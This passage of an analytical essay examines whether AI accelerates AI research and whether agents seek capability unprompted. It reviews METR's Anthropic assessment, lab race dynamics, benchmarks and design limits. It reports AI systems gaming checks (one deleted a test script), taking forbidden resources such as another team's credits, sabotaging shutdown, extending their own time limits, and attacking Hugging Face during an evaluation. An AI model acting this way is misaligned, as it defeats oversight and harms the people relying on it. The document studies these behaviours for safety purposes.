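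Anthropic's researchers also still do much of the work themselves. METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no bottleneck in methods, computation or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

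Readers can't examine most of the evidence, so they can't repeat METR's analysis. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR, which was fairly independent and had unusual access, could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on the removed material. It adds that much of this material was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

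Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under double, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

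Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, though it is hard to determine by how much. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

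### Does the assessment change the September conclusion?

A doubled pace might seem to show that the feedback loop has passed the threshold, but a weaker loop can also double the pace. Suppose outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing steadily. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength L below one eventually makes progress

1/(1 − L)

times as fast as it would be without the loop, and the pace then stays constant. Here L is the strength of the whole circuit, from better methods through better models and more research effort back to better methods, which has to exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself. With L = 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast. The September estimate of 9% per point corresponds to an L of about 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR's figure is therefore close to what one would expect if the September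 estimate were right.

A laboratory whose loop had passed one and whose pace was still climbing would also see this for a while. Telling these cases apart would require several more measurements of the pace, or a direct test of how much research output rises when a team gets a better model but no extra staff or chips. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising instead of levelling off, and one doubling isn't enough evidence for that.

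The assessment casts some doubt on the September conclusion. It provides better evidence than staff surveys that AI is already speeding up research, and METR found no sign that returns were falling sharply. It also counts somewhat against the view that extra AI labour is useless without extra computation, at least at Anthropic, since training computation didn't grow faster. But the computation used for experiments may have grown faster, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The two pieces of work also aren't fully independent, because Cunningham and Whitfill both work at METR.

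### Why rivals keep investing

A laboratory that would prefer slower progress still has reasons to keep spending on capability. Gan cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Laboratories within one country may be much closer to each other. In the table of finishing times, a laboratory that cut its research share from 50% to 40% finished 1.3 months later, so it would lose a one-month lead to a rival that made no cut.

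Two equal laboratories can each slow down or continue. Suppose each ranks the results for itself as follows, with 4 the best:

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory continues | 4 | 2 |

Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because a laboratory certain that its rival will slow down still does best by continuing. An agreement would need penalties or some other way of changing the results.

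Suppose instead that each laboratory is so worried about the technology that it would rather both slow down than win, so the 3 and the 4 change places. If both slow down, neither has a reason to speed up again, but a laboratory that slows down alone still gets the worst result. If we treat the ranks as amounts of value, a laboratory should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If falling behind were worth −6 instead of 1, it would have to be about 89% sure. So two laboratories that both want to slow down can continue at full speed because neither can see what the other is doing. Verification would help in this case.

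Anthropic's stated position resembles the second case. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said it would slow down or pause only if other laboratories at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify, since stopping alone would just change who leads. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, while METR was inside the company measuring how much its progress had accelerated. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. This evidence doesn't show which case the laboratories are actually in, because a laboratory that wants to win and one that is waiting for the others would both keep investing, and both could sincerely say they would prefer a slower pace for everyone.

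Laboratories also compete for customers and investors. Better models attract customers, and laboratories use the revenue to buy chips for the next model, so a laboratory that falls behind may later have less computing power to allocate. Anthropic was preparing to go public in the month METR's assessment appeared.

Laboratories in such a race could easily cut safety research, but in Gan's scenario cutting all of it would bring the finish forward by only about half a month. A laboratory with a comfortable lead has little reason to do that, but one that expects to win or lose by a few weeks might do it, particularly if it believes its rival already has.

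Competition also limits what outsiders can learn about the return on this investment. McCandlish defended the redactions partly because the details are commercially sensitive and partly because publishing what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the same details would help outsiders estimate how close a laboratory is to the threshold.

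## Do present AI systems seek more capability without being asked?

Omohundro's argument is about an AI system with an ordinary job that decides, unprompted, to make itself more capable so that it can do the job better. This differs from laboratories' heavy spending on more capable AI, which people decide on. Researchers have tested several behaviours close to the one Omohundro describes, mostly by giving agents a chance to take money, computing time or permissions that the rules don't allow. The agents rarely took it. But none of these tests offers an agent an upgrade to itself while it has other work to do, so they provide only indirect evidence.

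### What would count as evidence

To support Omohundro's argument, a system's behaviour should meet four conditions:

1. Someone has given the system a task other than improving itself.
2. It spends time, computation or money on becoming more capable.
3. Nobody told it to do so.
4. It does so because greater capability serves the task.

The bug-fixing agent would meet all four, in a small way, if it wrote its error-reproducing script without being asked because it had dozens of similar errors left to fix. Few people would worry about that, but an agent that took another team's computing budget for the same reason would be more worrying.

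An agent that people set up to improve itself does not meet the third condition, however inventive it is. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) built ways to measure their own performance and support later improvements without being specifically asked to, but the researchers had designed them to modify their own code. Self-improvement is also one of the long-term goals in *SchemeArena* (2026), a benchmark for scheming by AI agents, but the benchmark's scenarios assign that goal to the agent.

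Gaming a score doesn't count as seeking capability either. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to configure a server, then deleted the test script.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because a model might do something that looks instrumental for other reasons. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that the model may have misunderstood its instructions, may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, or may be repeating an association from its training text, which includes many stories about AIs that seek power. The paper gives the example of widely discussed experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown. A later analysis attributed much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

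An agent can also collect things out of habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could reach its goal by two equally short paths, one of which contained a key it didn't need. The key still influenced its route, much as in Salib's keys-and-chests example. Such an agent would seem to be planning ahead in a test where keys were useful, so a good test needs a version in which the resource is useless.

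### What models say they would do

Some early evidence came from questionnaires. Perez and colleagues (2022) had language models write large numbers of test questions, including some about whether a model would want to improve itself or have more computation. A model's answers to these questions may differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines that gap by asking models to predict their own behaviour. It concludes that they have a theory of how AI systems behave in general, but not an accurate model of themselves. Their predictions are also flattering, since for behaviours where a high rate is harmful, they were 0.15 lower for the model itself than for a generic agent. A model's denial that it would seek more resources is therefore not very reassuring. If a model says it would like more computing power, that is also weak evidence, because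 it may be describing what people expect of an AI.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025), goes beyond stated preferences. In 76 written scenarios, a model describes how it would handle a situation, and a second model judges whether the answer contains instrumental behaviour. The benchmark has six categories, none of which is self-improvement: avoiding shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Some scenarios also encourage the behaviour being tested, including one that tells the model to include any steps that people might not notice straight away.

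In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these scenarios to test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, makes instrumental answers more common. They followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Before preference training and the reinforcement learning that came after it, the model gave instrumental answers in 19 of the 76 scenarios. The number rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning and fell to 9 by the end. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22% over the same stages of training.

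So training a model to succeed at tasks didn't steadily make its answers more instrumental. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that solving a mathematics problem correctly gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Training for long projects with a budget might have a different effect. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, not much better than chance, compared with 88% at the end of training.

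The wording of the prompt matters even more than the stage of training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short instruction to each scenario given to a version of the Qwen3 model. The share of answers that counted as instrumental was 82% when the instruction encouraged the model to protect its ability to act, and 3% when it demanded openness and compliance with overrides. Both conditions included an added instruction, so neither figure measures what the model would do unprompted.

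### What agents do when a shortcut is available

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested behaviour rather than descriptions. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a limited budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In the cloud task, the shortcut was to move credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran every model three times on eight versions of each task, for 1,680 runs in all. Programs then checked the state of the computer to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

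Agents used a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, each using a shortcut in about 17% of its runs. The other eight models together used one in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did.

Comparing the task versions helps explain why agents did it. Each row in this table covers 210 runs, and some counts are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

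| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence on the fourth condition. Permission was the same in both, but agents hardly ever used the shortcut when it didn't help with the task. An agent following a habit, or imitating stories about power-hungry AI, should have used it more often. Telling the agent that success was critical had no effect, but blocking the official route raised shortcut use from 4 to 37.

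The agents' behavior looks more like trying to get around an obstacle than gathering resources in case they prove useful. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and found evidence in 83 that the agent was taking a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. In one run of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making the permitted savings, so it took the credits from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

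Two of the seven tasks come fairly close to testing whether agents seek capability. In one, the agent could submit a training job through an account with better access to computing power than the one assigned to it. In the other, it could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions, which would count as a small self-improvement if they helped with later work. Agents didn't often use either shortcut. Three other tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the remaining four, including these two, produced 13 cases in 960 runs, or 1.4%. The training job belonged to the user, so better access to computing power would have helped the agent finish its assignment without making the agent itself more capable.

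In *SysAdmin*, which uses longer sessions, Azarm and colleagues had seven models work as administrators of a Linux computer, with ten tasks per session and up to 25 turns per task. A judging model checked for behaviour beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. To check that the judge could recognise such behaviour, the researchers told one model to acquire privileges and resist being stopped. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, though subtler behaviour would be harder to spot.

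The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Confusion probably explains part of Gemini's rate. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks and often started the next one unprompted, guessing what to do from the task's name. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of zero partly because it gave up early on hard tasks.

A separate score for resource acquisition averaged 0.9%. It covered hoarding resources, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean an agent was trying to become more capable. GPT-5-mini had the highest score, 3.7%, yet its corrected rate for power-seeking as a whole was only 0.3%. The same judging model produced both results with different instructions, and the human corrections can't account for most of the gap. When the rates are this low, the exact numbers depend a good deal on the judge's instructions.

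As in *Instrumental Choices*, power-seeking was more common on difficult tasks. It occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Threatening to terminate agents that failed too many tests didn't increase power-seeking. Under this threat, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to fix tasks it had failed, and said openly that it did this to stay above the limit.

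A third study, which Elstner summarises, gave agents chances to acquire resources, preserve themselves or protect their goals in four realistic settings. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rate was 3% in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage agency could produce high rates, but prompts taken from real commercial agents rarely did.

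### Why low rates don't settle the matter

Most of these tests measure both whether an agent seeks a resource and whether it will break a rule to get it. An agent that obeys the rules will leave another team's credits alone, but it might still upgrade itself if nothing forbade it. The versions of *Instrumental Choices* that permit the shortcut avoid this problem. In those versions, agents used the useful shortcut in only 8% of runs, but they had little need for it, because they completed 98.9% of the tasks when the official route was open.

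The tasks were so short and easy that an upgrade would hardly be worth the resources it used, so the results aren't evidence against Omohundro's argument. Azarm and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark and suggest that future tests last days or weeks. The low rates are, however, evidence against the cruder idea that present models grab resources whenever they can.

Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts for signs that the agent had recognised the test and found clear ones in 11, nearly all from runs where the agent hadn't used the shortcut. A model could notice and not mention it, so the true number may be higher. Another limitation is that laboratories have released stronger models since *Instrumental Choices* appeared in May 2026 and *SysAdmin* in July.

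### Models with tools for rewriting themselves

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closer to offering models an upgrade. Stroganov gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape every answer a model gives. Each model started with an empty prompt and worked in a loop, where it could draft a new version, test it in trial conversations, adopt it, or declare that it had finished. In "freedom mode", Stroganov told the models that there was no goal, that they didn't have to improve themselves, and that they could stop immediately.

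Models adopted at least one new prompt in each of the 18 freedom-mode runs, 134 in total, and chose to stop in 15 of the runs. The Claude models stopped after one to seven versions, while GPT-4o continued to the limit of 20 in two of its three runs. These results are weak evidence about whether models seek self-improvement, because the model had nothing else to do and giving it tools for rewriting a prompt strongly suggests that it should use them.

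The changes also had little to do with capability. In freedom mode, the new prompts mostly described values such as honesty, curiosity and helpfulness. A search for words connected with domination, deception and power-seeking found none, although it would have missed those ideas if they were expressed less directly.

When the instructions did ask for a better version, only 7 of 18 runs stopped on their own, and much of the extra rewriting achieved nothing. Stroganov used a model to judge answers written under successive prompts, without labels showing which prompt produced which answer. For GPT-4o, neither prompt's answers were consistently rated better in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, the older prompt's answers were rated better in eight comparisons and the newer prompt's in three, with seven undecided. A model can therefore keep modifying itself for a long time without improving,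 so the number of modifications is a poor measure of how much capability it seeks.

The study shows that models with identical tools and instructions differ greatly in when they stop rewriting the prompt. A model that rarely judges its own work to be finished might spend too long on an upgrade for that reason alone. But rewriting the prompt took nothing away from other work, so the study doesn't show how a model would divide resources between improving itself and other tasks.

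### Incidents outside these tests

A few incidents have attracted attention because nobody set out to produce them. In 2024, the AI Scientist, a program for automating research, extended its own time limit. Nobody had told it to do so, and the extra time helped with the separate task it had been assigned. This comes close to meeting the conditions, but extra time is a resource, not a gain in capability. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* did roughly the same thing when an obstacle kept them from finishing a task.

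Another incident happened during the training of ROME, a model for agents described in *Let It Flow* (2025), when an agent diverted computing power without being asked. This would be evidence of seeking capability only if the agent took the power to get better at its work, and the diversion alone doesn't establish that. Reinforcement learning also makes a model try many actions, some of which serve no purpose.

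The largest incident is probably the least relevant to this question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, which is closer to gaming a score than to becoming more capable. The incident matters for safety because it shows that agents will go to great lengths for a result, but it is weak evidence that they seek capability.

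Incidents like these also have no comparison group. People hear about the run in which an agent did something strange but not about the thousands in which it didn't, so nobody can work out how often this happens. And nobody can go back and see what the agent would have done if the extra time or computing power had been useless to it.

### An experiment that would test it directly

A direct test would give an agent a long, ordinary task and let it choose between working and upgrading itself. Suppose each step of work completes one item, such as a corrected invoice. The documentation mentions, among other things, that the agent may edit its own control code. The edit takes ten steps and doubles the agent's speed. An agent that makes the edit first completes 180 items instead of 100 if it has 100 steps, but 10 instead of 15 if it has only 15 steps.

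An agent that seeks capability as a means should therefore upgrade when it has 100 steps and keep working without upgrading when it has 15. The researchers would also need a version in which the upgrade speeds up only unrelated work, and one in which they tell the agent to upgrade, to check that it can. The rules should allow the upgrade in all of these versions, since an agent might otherwise skip it only to obey them, though a further version could forbid it.

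| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent upgrades with 100 steps, but not with 15 or when the edit is useless | It seeks capability because it serves the task |
| It upgrades about equally often in every version | Habit, or a hint in the wording |
| It never upgrades, but can do so when told | It doesn't seek capability in this setting |
| It never upgrades, and fails when told | The edit is too hard, so the test says nothing |

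The test would need many runs because the rates in existing benchmarks are low. If an agent upgraded itself in none of 300 runs, one could be about 95% confident that its true rate was below 1%. The researchers should describe the edit in plain technical terms, because a phrase like "self-improvement" could lead the model to draw on stories about AI. They should also vary the kind of work, since an agent might upgrade itself when writing software, where building tools is normal, but never when answering letters.

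The agent that upgrades with 15 steps left completes five fewer items than it would have without upgrading, so it has made a mistake by the standard of its task. If it often did this, but didn't make the edit when the edit was useless, then either it is bad at the arithmetic or it values capability beyond what the task requires. Telling it exactly how many items it would complete with and without the upgrade would help to distinguish these explanations.

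## What could limit the pressure toward greater capability?

An agent that seeks capability only because it helps with a task has no reason to upgrade itself when the task is nearly done. Whoever sets the task can therefore remove that reason by giving the agent less to do. Other limits apply to the agent's design, to the rules its developer trains it to follow, or to the developer. A limit that stops an agent from rewriting itself may not stop its developer from ordering the rewrite.

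### Smaller tasks, deadlines and penalties

A bounded task or a deadline can leave the agent too little work to justify time spent on self-improvement. In the invest-then-work model, an agent whose capability grows by 5% an hour should never spend time improving itself if it has less than 20 hours. If its capability grew by 50% an hour, the limit would be two hours. A deadline short enough to discourage self-improvement in one generation of systems may therefore be far too long for the next. A deadline also fails if the agent cares about later tasks as well as the current one.

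A penalty on resource use can increase the pressure toward greater capability. The bug-fixing agent could finish its 100 bugs in 60 hours with better tools or 100 hours without them, so penalizing every hour makes the tools more attractive. The penalty does help with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. Suppose a correct pile is worth 1,000 units, the agent sees a 1% chance that its pile is wrong, and each recount halves that chance. The first recount is worth 5 units, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. If the penalty is one unit per recount, the agent stops after three.

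To discourage self-improvement in particular, designers have to penalize gains in ability. Turner's thesis develops such a penalty, called attainable utility preservation. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. A general upgrade changes those abilities a lot, so it incurs a large penalty, which may undermine the premise that the system can improve itself without sacrificing too much. But designers have to choose the size of the penalty, and an agent might escape it by building a helper whose abilities aren't measured.

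### Is "good enough" a stable goal?

A designer could also tell the agent to stop at a result that is good enough. Such an agent is called a satisficer, while a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that can stop once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth one unit and the target is nine, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

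Armstrong argues that an agent designed to settle for a good-enough outcome may still turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser would do at least as well by the agent's own utility function, because it never chooses a worse option over a better one. The agent might make this change if rewriting its decision rule is simpler than carrying out a complicated plan to reach its target.

A commenter on the essay gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would take the ten and expect an average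 of nine, so she rewrites herself to meet her target.

Sally wouldn't need the rewrite if she could choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it, but Armstrong points out that she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. Other commenters wanted to put the limit in the utility function. An agent that gets utility only for having between 8 and 11 paperclips would lose utility by becoming one that makes as many as possible. Armstrong replies that this agent is still a maximiser, just with a bounded utility function, and may recount its paperclips forever.

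The argument seems right about cases like Sally's, but it doesn't show that satisficers usually rewrite themselves. An agent that can reach its target by ordinary work doesn't need to, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which of several adequate plans it picks. This is a problem for a designer, because one adequate plan may be to start a helper with instructions to make as many paperclips as possible, and the helper would keep going after the satisficer's target was met. Aiming for "good enough" weakens the premise that the system acts to bring about the better futures, but only while the agent and its helpers follow that rule.

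### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that does have a definite rule for choosing among adequate plans. Its designers start with a base distribution, a set of actions with probabilities that they consider fairly safe, such as what a competent employee might do. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the employee, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the employee might take.

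No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, this gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution)/q

Suppose one in a million of the employee's actions would replace the agent with a maximiser. With q = 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking such an action in a single decision, even if the action ranks first. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of taking one at least once could reach 9.5%.

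This partly answers Armstrong, since a quantilizer will rarely rewrite itself if rewriting is rare in the base distribution. But programmers write tools and upgrade software every day, and a quantilizer that imitates them will too, so the method limits strange upgrades more than ordinary ones. It also limits how good the agent's plans can be. To find a plan that one employee in a million would think of, the designers need a q so small that the guarantee is very weak. A quantilizer is constrained because it doesn't try to bring about the best future it can find, so an owner in a hurry might not want one.

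### Automating research without a self-improving agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether anyone needs a self-improving agent. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, preparing data, training models and testing them. In Drexler's proposal, a separate AI service does each task, and people assemble the results into better services. The process as a whole is recursive, because better services speed up the development of the next ones, but no single service needs a goal that extends beyond its task.

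This limit applies to developers, who choose the design. Under it, we can no longer assume that a system with a goal of its own can obtain an improvement to itself. The limit isn't meant to slow the growth of capability, and Drexler expected automated research to go faster.

Critics answer that competition favours agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a system that can choose its own actions, data and computation will outperform one that only advises people. Supervision also takes time. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, an AI system needs ten minutes for each, and a person needs an hour to check each result before the next step begins. The project takes about 117 hours, compared with 17 for an agent that works without checks. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the supervised project still takes about 102 hours, while the agent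 finishes in under two. Cutting the checks from 100 to ten would reduce the supervised time to about 12 hours, but each check would then cover ten times as much work.

Developers have so far gone part of the way toward agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In that respect, Drexler's picture still fits better than Yudkowsky's seed AI. But the coding agents that laboratories use are more general than Drexler's services and work through many steps at a time. They also have an insider's access to code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future systems. Dividing the work among services wouldn't remove that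 danger if one of the services wrote the training code.

### Staying correctable

Developers who let a system modify itself might restrict which modifications it can keep. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that testing a system's current behaviour isn't enough, because a system that behaves well now may later be unable to learn from correction. They call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if, after any sequence of allowed changes, it can still take in new information from humans, including corrections and revised goals, and apply it beyond the case at hand.

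They locate the danger in three parts of the agent that it might change:

- The range of ideas it can represent. If it discards whatever doesn't help with its score, it may lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction about deception or consent.
- The rule by which it learns. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections might reduce the weight it gives to corrections.
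- The procedure that decides which changes to accept.

If each self-edit halved the weight an agent gives to corrections, seven edits would leave it below 1% of its original value. The agent would still improve at its job and the learning process would still run, so a test of its behaviour could easily miss the change. An agent that judges its future by its present goals has a reason to make such edits if correction interferes with those goals, though Wang and colleagues think an agent could lose the ability to learn from correction without wanting to resist it.

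The paper's proposed remedies include reserving some of the agent's capacity for future corrections and testing how far a fixed batch of corrections still changes it. The test seems a useful addition to ordinary ones, since benchmark scores don't measure how correctable an agent remains. The evidence is still thin, because the paper offers only a small study on synthetic data and does not claim to have validated its classification on deployed systems. An agent that anyone can re-teach is also a risk if someone steals it.

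A requirement that an agent remain teachable limits both the agent and the developer who approves its changes. It rules out some improvements. It also conflicts with the instrumental argument for self-improvement, which assumes that the agent's final goal will survive the change, because a teachable agent keeps its goal only until people decide to correct it.

### Rules written for models

Developers also publish rules about how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and rules out additional goals such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give very high priority to "not seeking to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways", among other behaviours.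 It also asks Claude not to influence the training of any model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have forbidden or would forbid if asked.

Under either document, the bug-fixing agent could write a script for its backlog but couldn't take another team's computing budget. The documents differ more when someone offers the agent extra power. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the agent's instructions call for the extra power. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to refuse power that it shouldn't have, which leaves more to the model's judgment.

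These rules give the agent a competing reason not to seek extra capability, but they leave all the premises of the instrumental argument in place, since extra capability would still help with the task. They hardly restrict the developer, because a model that helps to train its successor at the developer's request is still following them.

No published test measures how well models keep to these particular clauses. The nearest evidence is the *Instrumental Choices* benchmark, in which agents used forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked. The two models that never used one came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a test of ten models can't show that the written rules were the reason. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) is pessimistic that training can enforce such rules. He argues that current methods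 produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If so, the rules will be least reliable where a model is under most pressure to succeed, which fits the higher rate of shortcuts when the official route was blocked.

### Red lines for developers

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing or signed the resulting statement. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and it counts building new systems of similar or greater ability as improvement. The statement has no legal force, but if developers kept to it, their systems could not improve themselves on their own, as the argument for self-improvement assumes they can.

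Its effect would also depend on what counts as approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers approved a run of 80 rounds, but no person approved each change. Hardly any published system crosses the line if one approval can cover a whole run, but most do if every change needs its own, because people usually audit the outcome and leave the individual changes to an automatic test. Jackson takes up this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. She asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Attaching safeguards to a configuration makes sense because the same model can be harmless as an assistant and risky in a loop that accepts its own changes.

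### Thresholds in company frameworks

The leading laboratories have their own thresholds for automated research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold at a fivefold speedup lasting several months, or an AI agent better than human research scientists. Beyond that point, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

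The loop model of Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how early these warnings would come. If the pace has settled, a doubling of it corresponds to a loop strength of 0.5 and a fivefold speedup to 0.8, both below the strength of 1 at which acceleration would sustain itself. But the pace takes time to respond to a stronger loop, so a laboratory whose loop was strengthening quickly could pass a strength of 1 before it measured a fivefold speedup.

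Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and the report states that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November, METR's reviewers thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the companion estimate of a doubled pace to show that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" cross it.

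Part of the uncertainty is about how much of the speedup AI caused. METR's central figures imply that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double, but METR's range of uncertainty extends well above double. A threshold based on AI's contribution is hard to apply because nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI. Sarma and colleagues add that laboratories don't systematically report how much research they have automated or how much computation they give to experiments directed by AI.

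By the time it reaches the threshold, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. These measures make the next improvement more expensive but don't forbid it. The company can also change its policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the February 2026 version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had set the company back, including a delay in releasing its Mythos model. Those decisions are some evidence of restraint, but a competitor can't rely on them as it could on a binding rule.

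### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can make a threshold harder to ignore if the company lets it publish its findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had to rely solely on the company's internal report. METR had far more internal data for its November reviews, though Anthropic could still redact them.

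In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, as part of its plan for slowing down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes McCandlish as saying that METR's November work was separate from that commitment. Jurkovic and colleagues also expected different terms for future reviews. Evaluators leave every premise of the instrumental argument in place and can't order a laboratory to stop. They constrain it only indirectly, by giving governments, investors and rivals a better idea of what it is doing.

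### Slowing down

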